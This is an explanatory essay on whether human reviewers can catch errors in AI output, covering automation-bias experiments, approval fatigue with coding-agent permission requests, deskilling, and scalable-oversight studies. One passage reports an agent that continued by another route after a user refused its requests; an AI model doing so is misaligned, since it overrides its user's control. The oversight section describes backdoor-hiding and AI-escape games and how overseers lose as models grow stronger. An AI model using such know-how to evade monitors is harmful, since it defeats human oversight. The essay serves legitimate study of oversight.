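After the main task, the same 20 people spent 30 minutes working without AI. They first edited a plan and then criticised a finished notebook, both about how employees were adopting Copilot. Ma and colleagues had planted five flaws in each, and three more in the notebook.

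Fourteen people objected at some point to removing everyone who had never used Copilot, which made it impossible to calculate an adoption rate. Only three noticed that the scale of a chart made correlations close to zero look very different. Nobody pointed out that the code skipped a cleaning step described in the text, or that the write-up never stated the main result, that there was no relationship. A reader can object to a bad choice of data from the text alone, but has to compare the text with the code or the figures to find the faults that nobody caught.

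Participants raised the five flaws that appeared in both documents 39% of the time when reviewing the plan and 28% of the time when reviewing the notebook. A short plan may be easier to criticise than finished work, but the notebook always came second, and some people may not have wanted to repeat themselves. Ma and colleagues do not split these results by expertise or count false alarms, so we can learn more from them about the flaws than about the reviewers.

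Work by web agents has a similar problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 technology workers who had some experience of agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses websites to answer questions and keeps a record of its steps. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

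In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so the questions may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. It often did look reasonable in the detail a flowchart shows, because the mistake was in how the agent had carried out one of the steps.

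Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the list into a new display, linked it to the full record, and compared it with the original display. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The difference came from the 24 correct answers, of which people rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. People who caught an error did so faster with the new display.

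The display raised the average confidence of participants who accepted a wrong answer from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. It relied on the agent's own report of what it had done, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met was shown with a green tick. The three studies did not compare experts with novices, but they suggest that making work easier to read can't replace the ability to judge it.

Beginners can contribute even when they can't find technical errors. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, analysed the journals of 145 first-year software engineering students, who reported intervening in an AI's output 172 times. About 74% of these interventions addressed output that didn't suit the task, for instance because it was too generic or too complicated, and only 17% addressed errors. The course was mostly about requirements and design, which partly explains the figures.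 The figures also don't show what share of flaws the students caught, because the students decided for themselves whether an output was flawed, and the journals couldn't include faults that nobody noticed.

### How many planted errors experts catch

To measure what share of errors reviewers catch, researchers have to know where the errors are. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tested 12 people from universities in Taiwan, all with a degree and teaching experience. The participants watched 12 teaching videos and scored each one from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the scores and reasons given by EduPanel, an AI judge based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and rated how much they agreed. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. After screening, they had 26 planted errors to compare with 80 correct scores.

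The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. This is a *d′* of about 1.1, roughly half that of the capable data scientist in the notebook example. If an expert with these rates reviewed the notebooks, and each missed fault lost ten hours, the review would be worthwhile only if the agent got more than about 15% of the notebooks wrong. These rates were measured in real people, though on video scores rather than notebooks.

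The experts caught larger errors more often. They flagged 29% of the scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. A four-point error spans the whole scale, so the experts missed nearly half of the cases where the AI gave the lowest score to something that deserved the highest, or the reverse.

The 44% figure may be too high for AI errors in general, because Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that a reviewer could not verify from the video itself, as well as cases where the experts had no clear consensus. On the other hand, teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the experts' own scores agreed only moderately before they saw the AI's. One researcher also settled the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, but this is less worrying because the overall detection result hardly changed when Dong and colleagues tried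 five ways of setting the reference.

The experts changed their own ratings in 21% of cases after seeing a planted error and in 17% after seeing a correct score. They had given those ratings before they saw the AI's, so an expert who spotted a planted error usually had no reason to change anything. Dong and colleagues' conclusion that people often recognise a bad output without acting on it therefore seems too harsh. Of the roughly 65 ratings that experts changed after seeing a planted error, only 17% moved towards the error. In ordinary output review, the AI's draft goes ahead unless somebody objects, and this experiment can't measure how often people who privately disagree would object.

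### When wrong advice comes first

EduPanel had no novices. The best evidence comparing novices with experts comes from radiology, where researchers can show the same images to people at several career stages.

Later studies build on *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists at three levels of experience read 50 mammograms and placed each in a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. For each mammogram, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

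When the AI's suggestion was correct, experience hardly mattered. Inexperienced readers got 80% of the mammograms right, moderately experienced readers 81% and very experienced readers 82%. When the suggestion was wrong, these figures fell to 20%, 25% and 46%, so even the very experienced readers got more than half of those mammograms wrong. A hospital that looked only at cases where the AI was right would have thought all three groups equally good.

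This experiment used no real AI, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, so it measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI. The radiologists also never read the mammograms without suggestions, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, so some of the errors after a wrong suggestion might have happened anyway.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI program and once without, at least four weeks apart. Three were trainees with no more than a year of neuroradiology, three were certified radiologists and three were certified neuroradiologists. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

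Without the AI, the three groups judged these harmless spots about equally well. Each group gave 30 ratings, and the trainees were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of them, the general radiologists in 18 and the neuroradiologists in 19. After the AI marked the spots, the number fell to 7 for the trainees and 14 for the general radiologists but stayed at 19 for the neuroradiologists. The trainees also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times, up from 9.

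This is the clearest sign that experience protects against automation bias itself. The trainees had seen nothing wrong with most of these spots when they looked for themselves, but changed their minds after the AI disagreed. However, each group had only three people, so one unusually stubborn neuroradiologist would make a big difference to the result.

The same trainees also gained the most from the AI. Working alone, they found 69% of the real aneurysms, and with the AI they found all of them. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, although that drop could be due to chance. The neuroradiologists already found 94% of the aneurysms unaided. An AI can therefore greatly improve the work of beginners who are still poor at judging its output.

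Experts may also act on AI output they suspect is wrong. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted, because of the legal risk of ignoring it.

A newer experiment found a much larger difference between stages of training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 15 written cases to 20 radiology residents (doctors in specialist training). Ten were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their last two and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. For each case, about half of the residents saw a correct AI estimate of the cancer risk and the rest saw a misleading one, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the results.

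The early-stage residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check, in 77% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 45% when it was misleading. For the advanced residents, the figures were 91% and 89%. In cases of cancer, a falsely reassuring estimate cut the early-stage residents' accuracy from 92% to 48%. The advanced residents also recognised bad advice. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was correct and 1 when it was misleading, while the early-stage residents' confidence dropped only from 4 to 3.

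The advanced group would probably find real work harder. ChatGPT had written the cases, which described the findings in words, so nobody had to interpret an image. The misleading estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points. Someone who knows what a typical cancer looks like can easily see that a low risk estimate doesn't fit a description of one.

None of these experiments assigned expertise at random, because researchers cannot randomly assign years of practice. When studies compare senior and junior reviewers, the two groups may therefore differ in ways other than experience, for example because weaker trainees have left the field. Two randomised trials with physicians trained in AI tested factors other than expertise. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares wrong AI recommendations with error-free ones, and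 *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests a behavioural nudge on 72 physicians.

### What expertise changes

The two breast-imaging experiments allow a rough estimate of how well readers at each level of expertise can tell correct advice from wrong advice. A right answer after wrong advice counts as a hit, and a wrong answer after correct advice counts as a false alarm. This understates the hit rate somewhat, because a reader can reject bad advice and still choose another wrong answer.

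| Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 6 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 46% | 18% | 28 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage | 45% | 23% | 23 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced | 89% | 9% | 80 |

The levels are comparable only within each experiment because the tasks and errors were so different. In both experiments, the hit rate rises steeply with experience, while the false-alarm rate stays about the same among the radiologists and falls by more than half among the residents. Experience therefore seems to make people better at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply more suspicious of AI, which would also raise the false-alarm rate. It may also reduce false alarms, but only the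 residents' results suggest this.

By this estimate, the inexperienced radiologists had no measurable ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. They departed from correct suggestions as often as they gave the right answer after wrong ones. They resembled the reviewer in the earlier example who flagged notebooks regardless of whether they were faulty, although the radiologists were presumably trying hard.

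The hit rate can be treated as the chance that a reviewer examines the right place, multiplied by the chance that they recognise the fault there. Expertise mostly improves recognition. The data-science expert who handed everything to subagents had no chance of examining the right place, so their knowledge could not help. AI can also lower that chance by directing attention elsewhere. In a mammography study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed a cancer. The median share of cancers they detected fell from 71% to 39%.

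This may also explain why experience sometimes fails to help people catch AI errors. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters put in less effort and were less accurate when the AI was better, and the experienced recruiters accounted for most of the drop. The advanced residents, by contrast, were reading a short text in which the contradiction was visible. Expertise should help most with faults of that kind, and least when finding the fault means opening code that already seems to work. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently.

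### Does expertise carry over to neighbouring fields?

Organisations often have to use reviewers whose expertise nearly matches the task, such as a software engineer checking a statistical analysis or a general radiologist checking a brain scan.

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that experts can do worse than novices on problems from a neighbouring field. Experts learn to recognise patterns quickly and to trust what they recognise. If a problem uses familiar vocabulary but works differently, they will apply the wrong pattern without doubting it. Thinking harder may not help, because they will reason with the wrong model. A novice has no such pattern and may proceed more carefully.

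Mars presents this as an established pattern, but the paper is theoretical and has no new data, drawing instead on older research into forecasting, medical specialties and the transfer of skills. To test this directly, researchers would give the same faulty AI work to experts in the field, experts in a neighbouring field and novices, and measure both rates for each group.

The experiments above were not designed as such a test, but they come closest to one, and they suggest that expertise partly carries over. The general radiologists in the aneurysm study were swayed less than the trainees but more than the neuroradiologists. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, none of the five software engineers recognised the leaked label, even though they read code for a living (at least one of them never built a model), and neither did the three experts who were not data scientists. Without AI, people from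 different professions looked for different things. Designers questioned the purpose of the analysis and its charts, product managers asked about its audience, and the engineers and data scientists examined the method first. These results don't show neighbouring experts doing worse than novices, but with so few participants, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The teaching-video experiment has a plainer example of missing subject knowledge. One video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. The AI caught the error, but all 12 experts, who had teaching experience, accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored the video on their own. One of them commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

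## Why do expert reviewers lose the ability to judge?

The experts who accepted a wrong account of meiosis had never known enough biology to catch it. But people who do know a field can also lose the ability to judge AI work in it. This can happen because the AI becomes better at the task than they are, because it produces more work than anyone could attend to, or because their skill fades when the AI does what they used to do. The cause matters because rest and practice don't help a reviewer when the problem is that the AI is better at the task.

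### When the AI overtakes the expert

OpenAI's medical test HealthBench, released in May 2025, seems to show doctors as they were losing the ability to judge AI work. OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Together they produced 5,000 realistic medical conversations and some 48,000 criteria for scoring the replies. A criterion might award points for telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model applies the criteria, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

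OpenAI compared replies written by models, replies written by unaided doctors, and replies that doctors had made by editing a model's text. With models from September 2024, the edited replies scored higher than the originals, and the unaided doctors scored lowest. By April 2025, the newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored the doctors without help. When doctors edited the newer models' replies, they no longer improved them on average.

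That finding is about averages, though. A doctor who corrects one lethal dose in a thousand replies and makes harmless changes to the rest would hardly move the average, but would still be worth paying. Editing also tests more than judgement, since the doctor has to write a better reply in a chat format that, as OpenAI concedes, doctors don't normally use. The length of a reply can also sway automated graders, so doctors may have lost points just for being brief. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical AI tests, takes this effect of length into account.

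Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) gave the humans a better chance in HealthBench Professional, a successor with 525 cases drawn from clinicians' own work. Specialists in the relevant field did the tasks with unlimited time and web access, and the scoring adjusts for length. The specialists scored 43.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4, running in a product for clinicians, scored 59.0 (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1 (Becker, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*).

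OpenAI built this test and ran its own models on it, which calls for some caution, though about a third of the cases came from doctors who were deliberately trying to trip the models up. The bigger limitation here is that the specialists wrote replies and did not review any. A specialist whose own reply would score 43.7 might still spot what is wrong with one that scores 59. Doctors also wrote the scoring criteria in both tests, so they evidently still know what a good reply contains, even if a single doctor facing a single case seldom includes all of it.

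### When the expert's answer is the wrong one

Physicists have marked an AI's answer wrong when the mistake was their own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with a web browser and a code editor, solved 49 of them, at an average cost of less than three dollars each.

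At first, Astra seemed to have got several more wrong. Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

For example, a physicist might review the AI by solving each problem independently and flagging any answer that differs. Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the physicist is wrong 10% of the time, and they never give the same wrong answer. Over 1,000 problems, the physicist flags all 20 of the AI's errors, along with 98 of its 980 correct answers. That is an excellent result, with a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Yet the AI is right in about five out of six disagreements, and someone has to spend more time checking whether it is right in each one.

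A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, provided they can do the task at all and do it independently. Neither condition can be taken for granted. Some of the specialists had used AI tools on their own solutions, so humans and AI may start to make the same mistakes. Chandra and colleagues also doubt that any physicist could even attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

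The remaining errors also get harder to spot as the models improve. Some of the weaker agents' mistakes would have been obvious to an expert. On a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, two of these agents copied formulas from a paper about five dimensions without adapting them. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler mistakes, such as once taking its starting data from a relevant paper when the question had specified different data. These impressions come from a single run of each agent, but the pattern makes sense, because whatever makes a fault easy for an expert to notice probably makes it easier to train away.

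The notebook example made the generous assumption that the data scientist's hit rate stayed at 80% as the agent got better. Suppose 15 of the 20 faulty notebooks contain glaring faults, of which the data scientist catches 95%, and five contain subtle ones, of which they catch 35%. They catch 16 of the 20 overall, or 80%. If a better agent stops making the glaring mistakes, only the five subtly faulty notebooks remain, and the same person, no more tired or less skilled, catches 35% of them. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, *d′* falls from 2.12 to about 0.9. The agent would then have to get about 19% of notebooks wrong for review to break even, up from 8.5%, and this agent gets 5% wrong.

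### When nobody can supply the yardstick

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a related difficulty measuring what models can do. It rates tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and they state in the paper's full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

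One reason is that METR's method for measuring time horizons needs people who can finish the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that no human succeeded on some of them, so METR had to estimate how long they would take. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis also takes failed human attempts into account, which lengthens the models' time horizons by 28–47%. Such choices change the doubling time by less than 10%, so we can tell how fast the models are improving more clearly than how they compare with people.

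Models have not yet overtaken experts in some kinds of work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If experts miss a fault in this kind of work, tiredness or lack of practice is the more likely explanation.

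### Oversight as a function of the gap

It would be useful to know how quickly oversight gets worse as the AI pulls ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, made an early attempt to write this down. They treat oversight as a contest between a "Guard", who tries to catch misbehaviour, and a "Houdini", who tries to get away with it, and rate both sides with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

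1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The Guard wins 50% of the time when its rating equals the Houdini's, 24% when the Houdini is 200 points ahead, and 9% when the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

These ratings are for a particular game, and the aim is to predict them from general ability. Engels and colleagues measure general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They propose a curve with two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, a player is hopeless at the game and slightly more ability makes no difference. Above that level, skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability until a second level, beyond which more ability doesn't help. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw. The curve fitted fairly well when they had models write programs to play a simple counting game.

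They then ran four games that look more like oversight. The last column gives the projected chance of success when the supervised AI is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's job | Who gains more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after hearing two debaters | Overseer | 51.7% |
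| Backdoor Code | Find hidden behaviour in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

The percentages are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best odds. One option was a single step, in which the weak overseer checks the strong AI directly, so by their calculations direct oversight can do no better than these figures.

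These figures are also projections from fitted lines. In the backdoor games that Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest attackers succeeded little more than 50% of the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% depends on the lines continuing well past the data. I would put more weight on how much the games differ. An overseer's chances depend about as much on what they have to check as on how much weaker they are than the attacker.

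All the overseers were AI models, too. There seems to be no comparable curve for human reviewers, and one would be harder to draw because a person's performance changes over an afternoon. The closest follow-up with people is an experiment on how their performance changes over time.

### Too much to approve

A data scientist who needs half an hour per notebook can read 16 in an eight-hour day. If AI agents start producing 160 a day, the data scientist must either leave nine in ten unread or spend three minutes on each. In Lijo's search model, where a fault takes five minutes to find on average, even a reviewer who never tires finds only 45% of faults in three minutes, compared with practically all of them in half an hour.

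Real reviewers get tired. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve an agent's requests one after another stop paying close attention to them. The user is usually trying to get a job done at the same time, and would also have to keep the agent's plan, tools and earlier actions in mind to judge any single request properly. This is a position paper without measurements of its own, but some measurements now exist.

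Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users have stopped judging, since most of the requests are harmless and users are right to approve them. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they evidently still push back when asked about something they care about.

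Anthropic also had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

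Fatigue can explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but not why five in six testers approved the command while still fresh. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them careless. Anthropic was about to make the automated checker the default and had an interest in the result. It doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests, so the drop could mean that they got worse at spotting danger or just became more willing to approve any request.

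Still, the testers caught only six dangerous commands that the checker missed, so adding a human to the checker would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

People also turn permission requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports about agents and files, 80 of which involved automatically approved actions. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the request gave the user too little information. A request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so even an alert expert who sees only its name can't judge it.

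The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) may give some of these approvals out of habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving, rather than trust. One of them had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. Experience seems to change how people use their attention. Experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to measurements by Anthropic cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

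The obvious remedy is to ask reviewers for fewer approvals. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system which asks for more approvals can be less safe, because each one uses up attention. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose an agent makes 300 requests, of which ten are dangerous and evenly spread. A reviewer who sees them all, and catches 17% of the dangerous ones among the first 50 requests and 5% after that, stops 0.7 on average. If a filter instead forwards only the 20 most suspicious requests, including six of the dangerous ones, the reviewer is still fresh enough to catch 17% of those and stops 1.0 on average. The result is better even though the filter missed four dangerous requests, but in both cases about nine of the ten get through.

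Sending reviewers fewer requests doesn't always preserve their judgment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote their own rules for when an agent had to ask permission. They then saw fewer requests for actions beyond the agent's task, but approved more of them. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead under these rules.

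Mitchell and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility, that reviewers' fatigue could make the faults in future AI work subtler. Developers often train models on human feedback, and a tired reviewer tends to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as successes in training, models will learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next reviewer's job harder. Nobody has shown this happening at scale.

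### Skills that nobody uses

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine takes over, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails, because the operator no longer gets the practice. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that supervising them weakens the abilities that supervision needs.

The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark them on the screen. In a 2025 Polish study of 19 endoscopists, the share of unassisted examinations that found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, after AI had become routine. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the study only compared examinations before and after, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may also have changed.

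A larger trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
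|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the AI. After allowing for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

The trial was big enough to make this informative. The Polish decline corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, where 1 means no change. For all 13 Norwegian doctors together, the ratio was 0.95 before adjusting for differences between patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.11. That interval excludes 0.73, so a decline as large as the Polish one would be surprising.

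However, Pedersen and colleagues could have missed a real loss of skill in two ways. They didn't count polyps under 5 mm, and one of the trials summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* found much of the AI's benefit in the smallest adenomas, where doctors might come to rely on it most. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, and ordinary progress over more than a year could have hidden some deskilling. The AI never improved the experienced doctors' results, so perhaps they paid it little attention and didn't come to rely on it.

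AI use may also keep people from becoming experts in the first place, and randomised trials have tested how it affects learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial in which Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without. The AI group did not finish significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later test without AI. The developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants in total. AI help improved people's results while they had it but worsened them afterwards by about 0.4 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

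Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result with 211 participants. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly a quarter of that. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which makes the figure slightly less reliable. The gains were concentrated among people who had the AI explain things to them, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

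Together, these trials suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they have it. The evidence is only suggestive, because participants chose how to use it, and people who ask for explanations may be better learners anyway. A logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), did randomly vary the price of AI help, and so the temptation to use it. Participants' scores improved by 1.95 points without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI. This order is expected, but the statistical evidence for it is weak.

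These studies all measured unaided performance, not how well people review AI work. The two are closely related when the reviewer has to notice something the AI overlooked. Opportunities to practice may also be shrinking. Chandra and colleagues remark that some of their physics problems would have been good first projects for young researchers until recently, but no longer are because an agent can solve them for a few dollars.

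### Finding out which cause is at work

Suppose the data scientist used to catch 80% of planted errors and now catches 40%. One way to test for fatigue is to plant the same kinds of error in a few notebooks reviewed first thing on a Monday. If the catch rate recovers, fatigue was the cause, and Mitchell and colleagues list remedies such as enforced breaks, shifts, and fewer but more important decisions.

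If the data scientist's ability to judge doesn't recover, they can try building a model without AI, as they used to. If that goes badly, they are out of practice, and the natural remedy is to work without AI regularly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. There is little evidence yet on how much practice is enough.

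The data scientist may also miss faults while alert and as good at unaided work as ever, because the agent's faults have become too hard for them to detect. A training day would not stop them from approving the same bad notebooks. A test for this needs planted errors that resemble the ones the current agent makes. Errors copied from last year's agent are likely to be too easy, so a reviewer who catches them all may still miss the new ones. The test cannot cover faults that nobody understands, because somebody has to understand a fault to plant it.

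### Isn't judging easier than doing?

A reasonable objection to much of this is that people can judge things they could never make. A diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty, and anyone can check a completed sudoku that would have taken them an hour to solve. If this were generally true of AI work, it wouldn't matter much if AI surpassed its reviewers, because they could still judge work far beyond their own ability.

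People can judge some work that they couldn't have produced, especially when it comes with its own proof. OpenAI's agents recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and OpenAI released a formal proof with the solution. A computer can check such a proof line by line, so the reviewer only has to confirm that the theorem is the right one. A mathematician who could never have found the proof can do that. Counterexamples are similarly easy to check, as are solutions to equations, which a reviewer can substitute back in.

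Some of the games Engels and colleagues ran also support the objection. In Mafia, extra ability helped the players looking for the culprit more than it helped the culprit. In Debate, it helped the judge but not the debaters. They didn't find this in every game, and the players were models, but an overseer with two rivals pointing out each other's mistakes does seem to have an easier job than either rival.

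The answers to the physics problems were easy to check only because a specialist had already done the calculation. Chandra and colleagues asked for solutions that were "simple to verify but difficult to guess", and a reviewer who has the specialist's solution only needs to compare two numbers. A physicist without it would have to spend the day working out the answer, so judging Astra's number would be as hard as producing it. The specialists' solutions weren't entirely reliable, either. But when a specific disagreement led them to recheck their work, the specialists could find the error and admit it, so they had kept some ability to judge an answer they had failed to produce.

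The objection is weakest where work is good only if it has no faults. One bad line can make a program unsafe, so the reviewer has to understand all of it to know that it is safe. Medical advice is similar, because a reply can read well and still leave out the question that mattered. The doctors who could not improve the April 2025 replies had the whole text in front of them. The reviewer may also not learn for years, if ever, whether the advice was good, whereas the diner can judge the soup at once.

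Most jobs contain some work that is simple to check and some that takes judgement. PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, has agents carry out 100 tasks in a simulated patient-record system and grades them at 670 checkpoints. A program can check some of these from the record, such as whether the agent entered what the instructions called for. Others cover the agent's reasoning and documentation, and must be judged against written criteria. A doctor less capable than the AI could still check the entries, though a script would do it faster. The doctor would have the most trouble judging the reasoning.

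## What is gained by leaving AI work unreviewed?

The main argument for deploying AI unsupervised is that if the AI is the better judge, giving a person the final decision can make the results worse. For example, a doctor who can't judge an AI's reasoning can still overrule it, and will sometimes do so when the AI is right. The other argument is about speed and cost, because AI produces work faster and faster while people's reading speed stays the same.

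### When the weaker judge has the last word

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the magazine In-Mind, imagines an AI that gets 90% of diagnoses right, checked by doctors who would get 80% right on their own. Out of 1,000 patients, the AI is right about 900 and wrong about 100. The doctors improve the results only if they fix more wrong diagnoses than they spoil right ones. Even if they correctly fix every error they spot, their hit rate has to be more than nine times their false-alarm rate. The experts who watched teaching videos had a ratio of about four. The advanced radiology residents, at about ten, would barely meet that requirement.

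The hospital might keep the doctors anyway, because people are more comfortable with AI decisions when a human takes part. But as In-Mind points out, patients may then trust the diagnoses more even though they are no more accurate.

Experiments suggest that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

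When the AI alone outperformed people, adding a person made the results clearly worse than the AI's own (effect size −0.54). The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (effect size 0.46). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

One of the experiments shows this clearly, using the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which fits what the breast-imaging experiments found about expertise.

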